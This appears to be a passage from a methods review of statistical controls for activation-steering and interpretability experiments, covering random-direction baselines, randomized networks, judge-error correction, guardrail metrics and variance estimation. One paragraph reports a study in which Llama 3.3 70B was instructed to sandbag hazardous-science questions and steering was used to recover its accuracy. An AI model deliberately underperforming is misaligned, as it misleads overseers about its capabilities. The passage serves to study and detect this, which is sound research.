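The coin flips should have destroyed the concept, but a quarter of the rebuilt directions still pointed largely the same way as the original because the pair differences have a lot in common. If each difference has 3 units along the true direction and 4 along some unrelated perpendicular one, its total length is 5. As the number of pairs grows, random flips shrink both parts at the same rate, so the rebuilt direction typically keeps a cosine of about 3/5 with the original, whether there are 100 pairs or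 10,000. In Qwen, the predicted figure was 0.61 and the measured one was 0.58. All four rebuilt directions that beat the feature had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Luo and colleagues kept their planned verdict that the feature had failed this comparison. But losing to near-copies is weak evidence against a feature, and they recommend publishing the cosines along with the p-value.

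The p-value for such a comparison is

*p* = (1 + number of controls at least as strong as the feature) / (1 + number of controls)

This gives *p* = 1/321 ≈ 0.003 for the first two sets and 5/321 ≈ 0.016 for the coin flips, against a threshold of 0.01. The number of control directions determines the smallest possible *p*, so with 20 random directions *p* cannot fall below 1/21 ≈ 0.048, however many prompts there are.

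*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) treats its percentile comparisons as descriptive because it used only 20 directions per control set, but its averages are still informative. Over 109 steering settings, difference-of-means vectors moved the behavior by an average of 0.124 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). Random directions of the same length averaged 0.001, and controls matched by KL divergence or built from shuffled labels were also near zero.

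### The objection that random directions are not inert

Subtracting the effect of random directions from the feature's effect may seem wrong, because random directions do have an effect and a placebo is supposed to have none.

For small pushes, steering along *v* and −*v* has opposite effects. A random draw is equally likely to produce either direction, so the average effect over many draws is close to zero. This is how random directions can average 0.001 in one study while individual ones have large effects in another. The feature's effect has to exceed the spread of effects across random directions, and researchers need many draws to measure that spread.

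Strong pushes are different because *v* and −*v* can both damage the model, and the damage from one doesn't cancel the damage from the other. If garbled text scores high on the outcome, every strong push will look effective. The experiment needs a control that shares this damage to separate the feature's own contribution from what any strong push would do.

The choice of baseline changes the reported effect. At a strength of 16, the probe direction in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* raised the outcome by 23.7 points relative to a random direction when added, and lowered it by 17.8 when subtracted. Relative to no steering, the rise was 17.1 points and the fall was 24.4. Steering worked both ways under either baseline, but raising the outcome looks easier in the first comparison and lowering it looks easier in the second, so papers should report both. The random direction itself lowered the outcome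 by 6.6 points, and a single random direction cannot show whether that drop is general damage or a quirk of that draw. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) subtracted five length-matched random directions in turn, and its main index averaged 4.94, with a range of 4.84 to 5.06.

### Unrelated features and simpler directions

Random directions mostly point where the model's activations seldom go. A meaningful direction may have an effect simply because the model uses it for something. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this with function vectors, which are directions meant to carry a task. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had a normalized effect of 0.82, while four comparison directions of equal length ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In a Qwen model, the target vector scored 0.54 and a random direction 0.18, but three other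 structured directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A comparison with the random direction alone would have made the Qwen result look specific to the task.

An experiment on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) had the opposite gap. Researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to restore it by steering with 15 SAE features and measured

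recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Steering with some features related to evaluation or sandbagging restored more accuracy than steering with unrelated ones, but about as much as steering with features for expertise or truthfulness. A feature for Japanese emoticons also worked. A reader asked how much accuracy a random vector at the same layer would have recovered. This is especially important here because earlier researchers had restored the performance of sandbagging models with noise alone. The unrelated features were a useful control, but 15 hand-picked features can't show how much of the recovery would come from any disturbance to the model. Anthropic's safety tests of Claude use random features as controls.

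The choice of comparison matters most in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which studies AION-1, a transformer trained on telescope images and the catalogs made from them. AION-1 receives each image with a mask that marks where the survey's software detected an object. Moving the mask by 25 pixels without changing the image typically changed the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79%. Kendiukhov then added a direction to the model's activations and measured how much of the lost brightness came back.

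He trained 15 SAEs of different sizes, sparsity levels and random seeds. He built a steering vector from each SAE, using the features that responded most to a correct mask. He tested all 15 vectors on the same 192 galaxies, with pushes of equal length and a strength of 4 fixed in advance.

| Direction | Lost brightness recovered |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| 15 SAE directions | 26.0% to 74.7%, median 52.2% |
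| Difference of means | 64.3% |
| Principal components | 68.1% to 73.4% |

With only the random control, Kendiukhov could have reported that all 15 SAEs succeeded. But 13 of them did worse than the difference of means, which takes one subtraction to compute. Three SAEs with 32,768 features that differed only in their training seed recovered 54.2%, 69.7% and 52.2%. Only one of them beat the difference of means, so a researcher who had trained a single SAE could have reached either conclusion.

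The study covers only one layer of one model. Kendiukhov also chose features by how differently they activated rather than by their measured effect. Guo and colleagues proved that such activation statistics do not determine an intervention's effect, so better-chosen features might have improved the SAEs' results.

Kendiukhov's results also show why a control has to run at every strength. At strengths of 6 and above, the random control recovered as much as 48%. In a separate experiment with a different strength scale, doubling the strength from 4 to 8 raised the difference-of-means result from 46% to 89% and the random control from 5% to 66%. The difference-of-means result was higher at the greater strength, but its lead over the random control fell from 41 points to 23.

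### Randomized networks and random circuits

These controls all use the trained model, but researchers can also apply their whole method to an untrained network and see whether it still finds something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The 2025 paper cites similar results in AI, including SAEs that found interpretable-looking features in transformers with random weights.

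The proposed remedy is to repeat the analysis on many randomized copies of the network and calculate *p* with the formula above. In one test, the researchers trained linear probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the sentiment is already in the words and remains after they pass through random layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomized copies.

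A fully randomized model is a suitable control when researchers find and label a feature. It is less suitable for steering, because it produces gibberish and its refusal rate is meaningless. Researchers can keep most of the model working by instead randomizing a single block, rotating the activations at one layer or shuffling the labels used to build the direction. Several of these controls take no more than one run of the model.

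*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of error, which have different remedies:

- *Estimation error* comes from too few prompts or seeds, or from missing corrections for multiple tests. Standard statistics deals with it.
- *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. For example, a behavior may depend on many directions when the researchers allow only one.
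- *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Claim mismatch* means that researchers measured one quantity and made a claim about another, such as measuring a steering effect and concluding that the model uses the feature.

Randomized networks help with many claim mismatches, but they don't solve non-identifiability. Consider a network that copies its input *X*, either 0 or 1, into two components *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either component reproduces the output perfectly with the other switched off. Each would easily beat a random component, so a researcher could publish either one as the mechanism. Setting *A* to 1 when *X* is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out *B* alone as the explanation. The same experiment on *B* rules out *A* alone.

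Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made early use of random controls inside the trained network in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. A circuit is a small subnetwork that supposedly carries out a task, such as completing a repeated sequence. They tested two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand and four they had discovered. For each discovered circuit, they drew 100 random circuits to test whether it beat at least 90% of all such random circuits. To pass at the 5% level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

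Shi and colleagues found that removing any of the four candidate circuits did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit drawn from the rest of the model. When they drew the random circuits from the whole model instead, this was no longer true of one candidate, the circuit for completing the documentation of computer code. Random circuits from the whole model can overlap with the candidate, much as Luo and colleagues' coin-flip directions overlapped with the feature. Shi and colleagues concluded that the discovered circuits fell short of the ideal but were far from random.

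### A plain instruction in the prompt

Medical researchers often compare a new drug with the best existing treatment instead of a placebo. For steering, the existing treatment is to ask the model for the behavior. Wu and colleagues made this comparison in AxBench, scoring outputs from 0 to 2. The averages cover two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
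| Fine-tuning, three variants | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| One direction trained for the concept (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

Unequal tuning doesn't explain the gap. Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each concept, while prompting had no strength to tune, although a language model wrote the prompts. ReFT-r1 steers with a single direction, as the SAE does, but scores more than three times as high, so using one direction can't be the only reason the SAE does poorly.

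Replies to AxBench have concentrated on choosing better features and on tuning, which narrow the gap between steering and prompting but don't close it. Wu and colleagues themselves suspected the automatic labels, which often describe particular words instead of the broader concept. They tried choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labelled text, but that scored 0.157, slightly below the original choice. Arad and colleagues' filter for high output scores helped more, but even its best result, 0.55, is below the lowest score for prompting in AxBench, 0.698. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, a lower temperature and a penalty on repeated words made the steered text more fluent, and steering up to eight features at once added little, but the instruction to mention the tower still worked better.

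Steering a feature can have a real and specific effect on how often a model mentions a bridge, even if asking the model to mention the bridge works better, so a more effective prompt does not refute a causal claim about the feature. The comparison with prompting matters when researchers present steering as a practical tool. It matters less when they cannot change the prompt, for example because they want to know how the model would respond to that exact text.

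### The smallest effect worth caring about

A large enough sample can also make a trivial advantage over a random direction statistically significant. To avoid treating such an advantage as important, researchers can choose the smallest effect that would matter for their purpose, *m*, before they see results, and compare the confidence interval with *m* instead of zero. The effect is large enough to matter if the whole interval lies above *m*, and too small to matter if the whole interval lies between −*m* and *m*. If the interval includes *m* or −*m*, the experiment was too small to show whether the effect matters.

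For the unknown-entity feature near the top of its natural range, Che and Li's interval for the change in abstention ran from −1.2 to 4.2 points. Compared with zero, this change is not significant, but that could mean there were too few questions. If *m* is set at 5 points, we can conclude from the same data that the effect is too small to matter. Using *m* also means that adding prompts no longer favors a positive finding, because if the true effect is below *m*, more prompts make the interval less likely to end up above *m*.

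Shi and colleagues built a tolerance of this kind into one of their tests. They treated a circuit as equivalent to the full model if its share of wins against the model was between 40% and 60%. The two hand-built circuits passed, and the four discovered ones failed.

In A/B testing, if a new checkout page must raise purchases by 0.5 points to pay for itself, the shop needs evidence of a rise at least that large, not just one above zero. A steering experiment can likewise set a minimum for the difference between the feature's effect and that of its random controls, which guards against effects that are trivial or not specific to the feature.

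### Checking the apparatus

Companies check their testing software with A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. If more than about 5% of these tests come out significant, something is wrong with the assignment of users, the recording of outcomes or the statistics. The equivalent check for steering is to run the model at strength zero with all the intervention code switched on. This check can be much stricter, because the logits should be identical to those of the unsteered model, not just similar on average.

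Suppose researchers clamp an SAE feature to the value it already has. This zero-strength run should change nothing. But if their code replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and doesn't add back the reconstruction error, the logits will shift. If the researchers skipped this run, they would count that shift as part of the steering effect.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that the same version of a software library rounded numbers differently on Windows and Linux. He therefore requires results to be identical only within one fixed computing environment, and elsewhere allows a relative difference of 1 in 10,000.

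A zero-strength run can't reveal that the steering code never changes the activations, because the output would then match the unsteered model's at every strength. Researchers therefore also need a planted feature, one whose effect they know beforehand. Bal audited SAE features in a small artificial network whose true features he knew. He matched each true feature with the most parallel SAE direction, ignoring the sign, so a match could point the opposite way. His first steering code always pushed in the positive direction. In one test network the match did point the opposite way, with a weight of −0.82, and the push drove the output below zero. The network's last step replaced negative values with zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

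On a real model, a researcher might have concluded that the feature did nothing. Bal caught the error because he knew the effect had to be positive. He rewrote the code so that nobody can steer without specifying a sign, and he kept the case as a permanent test in which the wrong sign must give exactly 0.0 and the right sign must give a positive effect. His 37 tests include other cases with answers he could work out on paper.

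An effect of exactly zero can also be real. In an SAE that Bal had deliberately degraded, 17 of 22 matched features never activated when the true feature was present, so ablating them changed nothing. He therefore reports each effect alongside how often the feature activates, to distinguish features that were never active from those that were active but had no influence.

Strict criteria also need to be tested on a known positive case, because a failure might otherwise mean only that the criteria are impossible to meet. Luo and colleagues required the effect on the least responsive questions, as well as the average effect, to beat the controls. The sycophancy direction failed on the least responsive questions against all three sets of controls. As a positive case, they ran a similar test on a direction that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite,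 but failed in both when they allowed the odds of the coin flips to deviate from even by up to 10%.

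## Measuring the behavior and the uncertainty

Steering researchers need a rule that turns text into a number, whereas software in an A/B test can just log a purchase. Steering can change how well the rule measures the behavior, as well as the behavior itself. Researchers also have to estimate how much the result would change if they repeated the experiment.

### Logits, keywords and judges

The outcome that takes the least compute to measure is a logit difference, such as the logit for answer A minus the logit for answer B. It requires no sampling and reveals shifts too small to change the model's answer, but it can reflect a preference for a letter rather than a change in behavior. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested this with questions about social norms. The researchers built the steering directions using A for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", then kept the directions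 fixed and changed what the letters stood for. With the original lettering, steering improved the target answer's score relative to its rival by 4.63. When A, B and C stood for "normal", "expected" and "taboo", steering still favored the old target letters by 3.07, while the relative score for the intended meaning fell by 0.97. The letters had a larger effect than the meaning in all five relabelings. On a different dataset, about the morality of everyday actions, the meaning had the larger effect, so researchers need to run this check for each task.

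A score that follows the meaning may still not predict what the model writes. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) acknowledged that open-ended text was the setting of real interest, but relied mainly on multiple choice because text was hard to score objectively and earlier work had found that the two generally agree. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested that agreement. It chose steering settings for four models on multiple-choice questions, then had a judge score their free-text answers from 0 to 4:

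| Behavior | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended when steered in both directions. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when predicting which individual prompts would respond to steering. An activation's position along the steering direction predicted success for some multiple-choice datasets, but did so inconsistently for open-ended text.

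Keyword counts work on free text and always give the same result for the same text. They suit concrete concepts such as a bridge, but not abstract ones such as sycophancy. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) also measured the probability of relevant words, which can reveal a shift even if none of the words appears in the sampled text. But a raw count also gives an excellent score to a model that writes "bridge" forty times in a row, and automatic repetition detectors miss some degraded text.

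A judge can recognize a refusal in unfamiliar words and can score almost any behavior, but its errors are harder to predict than a word list's.

### Why judge errors need not cancel

It is tempting to assume that a judge's errors cancel because the same judge scores both conditions. For a judge that answers yes or no, this depends on two numbers. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of texts with the behavior that the judge flags. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share of texts without it that the judge correctly leaves alone. If the behavior's true rate is *θ*, the judge will on average report

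*p* = *θ* *q*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the same with and without steering, the reported effect is the true effect multiplied by *J* = *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. An imperfect judge then makes the effect look smaller, but doesn't produce an effect where there is none.

Steering changes the text, so it can also change the judge's error rates. Suppose the behavior never occurs, with or without steering. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of ordinary text and 10% of text degraded by steering, steering will appear to increase the behavior by 7 percentage points. Using more prompts will narrow the confidence interval around that estimate but will not correct the bias.

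Researchers have found uneven judging errors in steering experiments. For *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two authors checked a judge's labels on 100 generated texts. Human agreement was 99% for the label "formal" and 55% for "informal", so a measured shift toward informality would be much less trustworthy than one toward formality. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sensibly gave its judge a separate label for corrupted text and reported 94% accuracy against a human annotator. But high overall accuracy does not rule out a false effect, since even the judge in the invented example is right 93.5% of the time if half the texts are steered.

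The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978 and comes from the problem of estimating how common a disease is with an imperfect test. It solves the equation above for *θ*:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ from a calibration set, a sample of texts that humans have also labeled. In the invented example, suppose *q*₁ is 0.9 in both conditions. With the correct specificity for steered text, the corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0. If the researchers calibrate only on ordinary text, they get (0.10 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 ≈ 0.08 for the steered model and 0 for the unsteered one, so the correction increases the false effect from 7 points to 8. To avoid this error, they need human labels for both conditions.

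Those labels also limit the precision. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²

where *n* is the number of texts the judge scores, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of human-labeled texts without and with the behavior. Suppose humans have labeled 100 steered texts without the behavior, and the judge wrongly flags 10 of them. The corrected rate then has a standard error of at least 0.03 / 0.80, or about 3.8 points, even if the judge scores a million texts. A rare behavior causes a further problem, because humans may find too few examples of it to estimate *q*₁.

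The correction can fail badly when *J* is small. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used judges to compare the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. For one judge, *J* was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. That judge gave the following estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
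|---|---|---|
| Answer key (the truth) | 4.8 | |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the judge's error much worse, and separate calibration left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts with the human-labeled texts and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

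human average + *λ* × (judge's average on all texts − judge's average on the labeled texts)

The weight *λ* shrinks toward zero as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate is roughly the human average. Here the PPI++ estimate had the right sign but was too large in magnitude. Fiedler recommends reporting *q*₁, *q*₀ and *J* for each model, along with the difference in *J*, and weakening the claim when these look bad. He compared two different models, but the judge's accuracy can also differ between a steered model and its unsteered version.

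Some steered texts are never judged. *How Far Can You Steer?* grouped each prompt's three answers (steered down, unsteered and steered up) and dropped the whole group if any answer failed to finish. It dropped 12 of 288 groups, all from Llama 3.1, which lost 7 of 24 groups for refusal and 5 of 24 for hallucination. The resulting averages cover only the prompts on which the model could still finish its answers when steered. Researchers should report failures to finish as an outcome of steering.

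### Guardrail metrics

Companies that run A/B tests also track guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even though they aren't the target of the test. A shop that tests a new checkout page might track loading times and refund requests. Steering experiments can use guardrail metrics in almost the same way, and the usual ones are coherence and accuracy.

In 2024, Bhalla and colleagues proposed an early measure, the coherence–intervention trade-off. They increased the steering strength, defined by how far the activations moved, and measured how often the intended concept appeared and how coherent the text remained at each step. Llama 3.1 8B scored coherence, which covered grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. The 210 prompts were open-ended, such as a request for a favorite dad joke, so that almost any concept could fit into a good answer. Even in this easy setting, interventions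 often damaged coherence, and simply prompting the model worked better.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer in a harder setting, where the behavior could conflict with the task. Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a description of a behavior, finds SAE features that distinguish examples of it, and chooses a value for each feature. The 14 behaviors included being funny, concise, empathetic and misleading. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions with step-by-step reasoning. A judge scored the behavior and coherence of the responses, and Sprejer and colleagues checked the final answers against the answer key.

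| Model and method | Behavior score | Coherence score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

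Compared with no steering, Auto Steer raised the behavior score by 0.56 points on the smaller model and lowered accuracy by 17.8 points. On the larger model, it raised the behavior score by 0.48 points and lowered accuracy by 12.1. The abstract reports slightly larger losses because it compares Auto Steer with prompting.

These averages combine different cases. MMLU answers already scored 4.9 for professionalism without steering, so steering could add almost nothing. Humor started at 1.0 and rose sharply, but the smaller model's accuracy fell to 32.2%. Sprejer and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so part of the drop may reflect formatting failures rather than lost knowledge. The judge had to score behavior in text with an average coherence of 2.2, and its error rates there may differ from those on ordinary text. The accuracy figures don't depend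 on the judge, so they are the strongest part of the evidence.

A guardrail also needs a limit on acceptable loss. *How Far Can You Steer?* allowed losses of up to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three benchmarks and accepted a steering strength only if the lower confidence bound for every benchmark stayed within the limit. This is stricter than checking that no loss is statistically significant, because a small test can easily miss a real loss. For each of 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction, the paper chose the most effective acceptable strength, which could be zero, and then tested that choice on new questions.

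| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Still within the limit and effective on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 interventions still changed the behavior on new questions, so most of the failures came from the guardrails. The interventions that failed may not have caused real damage. If steering switches 5% of 1,500 answers between right and wrong, the accuracy difference has a standard error of about √(0.05 / 1,500), or 0.6 points. The lower bound is then about 1 point below the estimate, and a harmless intervention would fail about half the time on that benchmark alone, so a limit this tight needs a larger test set.

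Guardrails limit damage only on the benchmarks they include. At the 3-point limit, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems outside the three protected benchmarks. With only 64 math questions, 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods using a wider set of guardrails, covering language quality, task capabilities, safety and reliability. It averaged eleven kinds of damage with equal weights. No activation steering method produced more of the intended concept than the main prompting method without also causing more average damage. The methods ranked differently on the individual measures, so the average can't replace them.

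### Where the variation comes from

A steering result can change for at least five reasons:

| Source of variation | How to reveal it | Do more prompts average it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Draw new prompts from the same population | Yes |
| Random sampling of answers | Run the same prompts again | Yes |
| Examples used to build the vector | Rebuild it from other examples | No |
| The SAE's training seed | Train another SAE | No |
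| Choice of judge | Use another judge model or other instructions | No |

Which sources of variation belong in the error bar depends on what is being estimated. The examples used to build a vector are fixed if the claim is about that one published vector, but they are a source of error if the claim is about the concept or the method. In that case, researchers should rebuild the vector several times from different examples. Yang and colleagues include a measure of how much a method's benefit varies across training sets of the same size. The SAE's training seed can matter too, as it did in Kendiukhov's galaxy experiment.

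The judge can contribute more error than the prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate the safety of 141 answers from four models. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. In the paper's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small. Adding answers doesn't solve this, because part of the variance shrinks only when judges are added. If one judge rates many answers, the result is a narrow interval around that judge's opinion.

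Messing measured the average score, though, and a steering effect is the difference between scores with and without steering. If one judge is stricter than another by the same amount in both conditions, the difference is unaffected. Judges can still disagree about how much steering changed the text, and researchers can measure this disagreement by calculating the effect separately for each of several judges.

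### Why 2,000 answers are not 2,000 observations

Suppose researchers sample 20 answers to each of 100 prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, because a model refuses some requests nearly always and others almost never. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity inflates the variance of the average:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. With 100 prompts, *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 2,000 answers give as much information as about 2,000 / 10.5 ≈ 190 independent ones. At a refusal rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.6 points, compared with 1.1 if all 2,000 answers were treated as independent. Even with unlimited answers per prompt, the effective sample size can't exceed 100 / 0.5 = 200.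 Generating one answer to each of 2,000 different prompts would take the same amount of compute and give about ten times as much information.

A/B testers face the same problem when one customer opens many pages. If a company assigns customers at random, it has to treat the customer, not the page view, as the unit of analysis.

When the clusters are uneven, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a more general formula, which it takes from earlier work by Evan Miller:

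SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, *s̄* is the overall average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers to the same prompt. If scores for the same prompt tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

### What pairing gains

The per-prompt effect *τ* is also useful for reducing error. For one prompt, let *A* be the score with steering and *B* the score without it. Then

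Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The model often refuses the same prompts with and without steering, so the covariance between the two outcomes is usually positive, which reduces the variance of the difference in refusal rates. An unpaired comparison uses different prompts in each condition, so it doesn't get this reduction.

Continue the example with 100 prompts per condition and average refusal rates near 50%. Assume that a prompt's true refusal rates with and without steering have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. The standard errors of the steering effect are:

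| Design | 1 answer per prompt and condition | 20 answers per prompt and condition |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts in each condition | 7.1 points | 5.1 points |
| Same prompts in both conditions | 5.2 points | 1.9 points |

With 20 answers per prompt with steering and 20 without, pairing reduces the error as much as using seven times as many prompts would. Repeated answers also help more here than they did for a single refusal rate, because pairing removes most of the variation between prompts. The main error left comes from randomness in the sampled answers, which repeated answers average out.

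Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in comparisons between models. On a test of 164 programming problems, with one answer per problem and no pairing, the difference between two models with about 50% accuracy has to be 11 points to be significant. Pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that sampling noise in paired comparisons was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

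The simplest correct analysis of the example is to average each prompt's 20 answers in each condition, subtract, and treat the 100 differences as the data. The standard error of the average effect is their standard deviation divided by √100. Researchers can also use a bootstrap, which needs no formula. They draw 100 prompts at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keep all of each drawn prompt's answers from both conditions. They calculate the average effect, repeat this 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

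The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters in this way. Sometimes a cluster contains several prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because the paraphrases of one question are not independent. Similarly, researchers who generate 100 prompts from five templates and want to generalize beyond those templates have five clusters, which is too few for a trustworthy interval.

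### Repeating a whole analysis

All these calculations treat the intervention as fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines what happens when researchers repeat the search that produced the intervention. It studies circuit discovery, which scores the connections (edges) between a model's components and keeps the most important ones. An edge's score is the change in the model's output when the edge's value comes from a corrupted version of the prompt, such as one with a different name or number.

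Méloux and colleagues first computed exact edge scores in GPT-2 small. Across prompts for the same task, an edge's score typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. Exact scoring is slow, so researchers normally use a gradient approximation, similar to the first-order effect *α* of Guo and colleagues. With the approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then ran the full search on 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, for three tasks and three small models. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

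*J*(*E*₁, *E*₂) = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

They also measured the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. Besides resampling, they tried paraphrases and new prompts from the same generator.

| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample of the prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
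| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

At an overlap of 0.56, two circuits with 20 edges each share about 14. Statisticians use the bootstrap to imitate a new sample, but new prompts gave more stable circuits than the bootstrap did. The 0.56 may therefore exaggerate how much an ordinary replication would differ. The two Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small.

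Analysis choices mattered even more. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using a task that requires a year later than the one in the prompt. One version found 28 edges and another found 10, with an overlap of only 0.09. Their circuit errors were 0.19 and 0.20, so this measure of quality barely distinguished them. On a task about identifying the right person in a sentence, overlap with the most typical circuit fell as low as 0.07. But the outputs of all seven circuits for that task differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts, so the instability may partly reflect a search that found no good circuit.

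When Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts with random noise, the edges that seemed important changed with the amount of noise. They recommend varying settings like this one and reporting the average overlap between the circuits found in at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

A list of edges is less stable than an average steering effect. A tiny change in score can drop an edge that was just above the cut-off, but would barely move an average. The Jaccard index also gives borderline edges the same weight as central ones, so the overlap could be low even if the central edges are stable. But steering experiments have a similar selection step when researchers rank thousands of features and keep a few. To include that step in the error bar, they can choose the features again on each resample, rebuild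 the direction, and measure its effect on prompts not used to choose the features.

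## Testing many features: false discoveries

Suppose researchers steer 1,000 features one at a time and test each for an effect on refusal at the 5% significance level. Suppose also that only 50 of the features affect refusal and that each test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. On average, the tests will pick out 50 × 0.80 = 40 features that affect refusal and 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 that don't, so about 54% of the findings will be false.

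Useless features outnumber real ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among the useless features produces more findings than a high success rate among the real ones. This happens even though each test worked as designed.

### Two error rates

The traditional remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false finding. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for 1,000 features, 0.05 becomes 0.00005. This eliminates nearly all false findings but also most of the true ones.

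The false discovery rate (FDR) is a looser target. It is the expected value of

(false findings) / (all findings)

where the fraction counts as zero if there are no findings. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced it in 1995 together with a procedure for controlling it. In the example, assuming independent tests and normally distributed errors, the three approaches would give roughly these averages:

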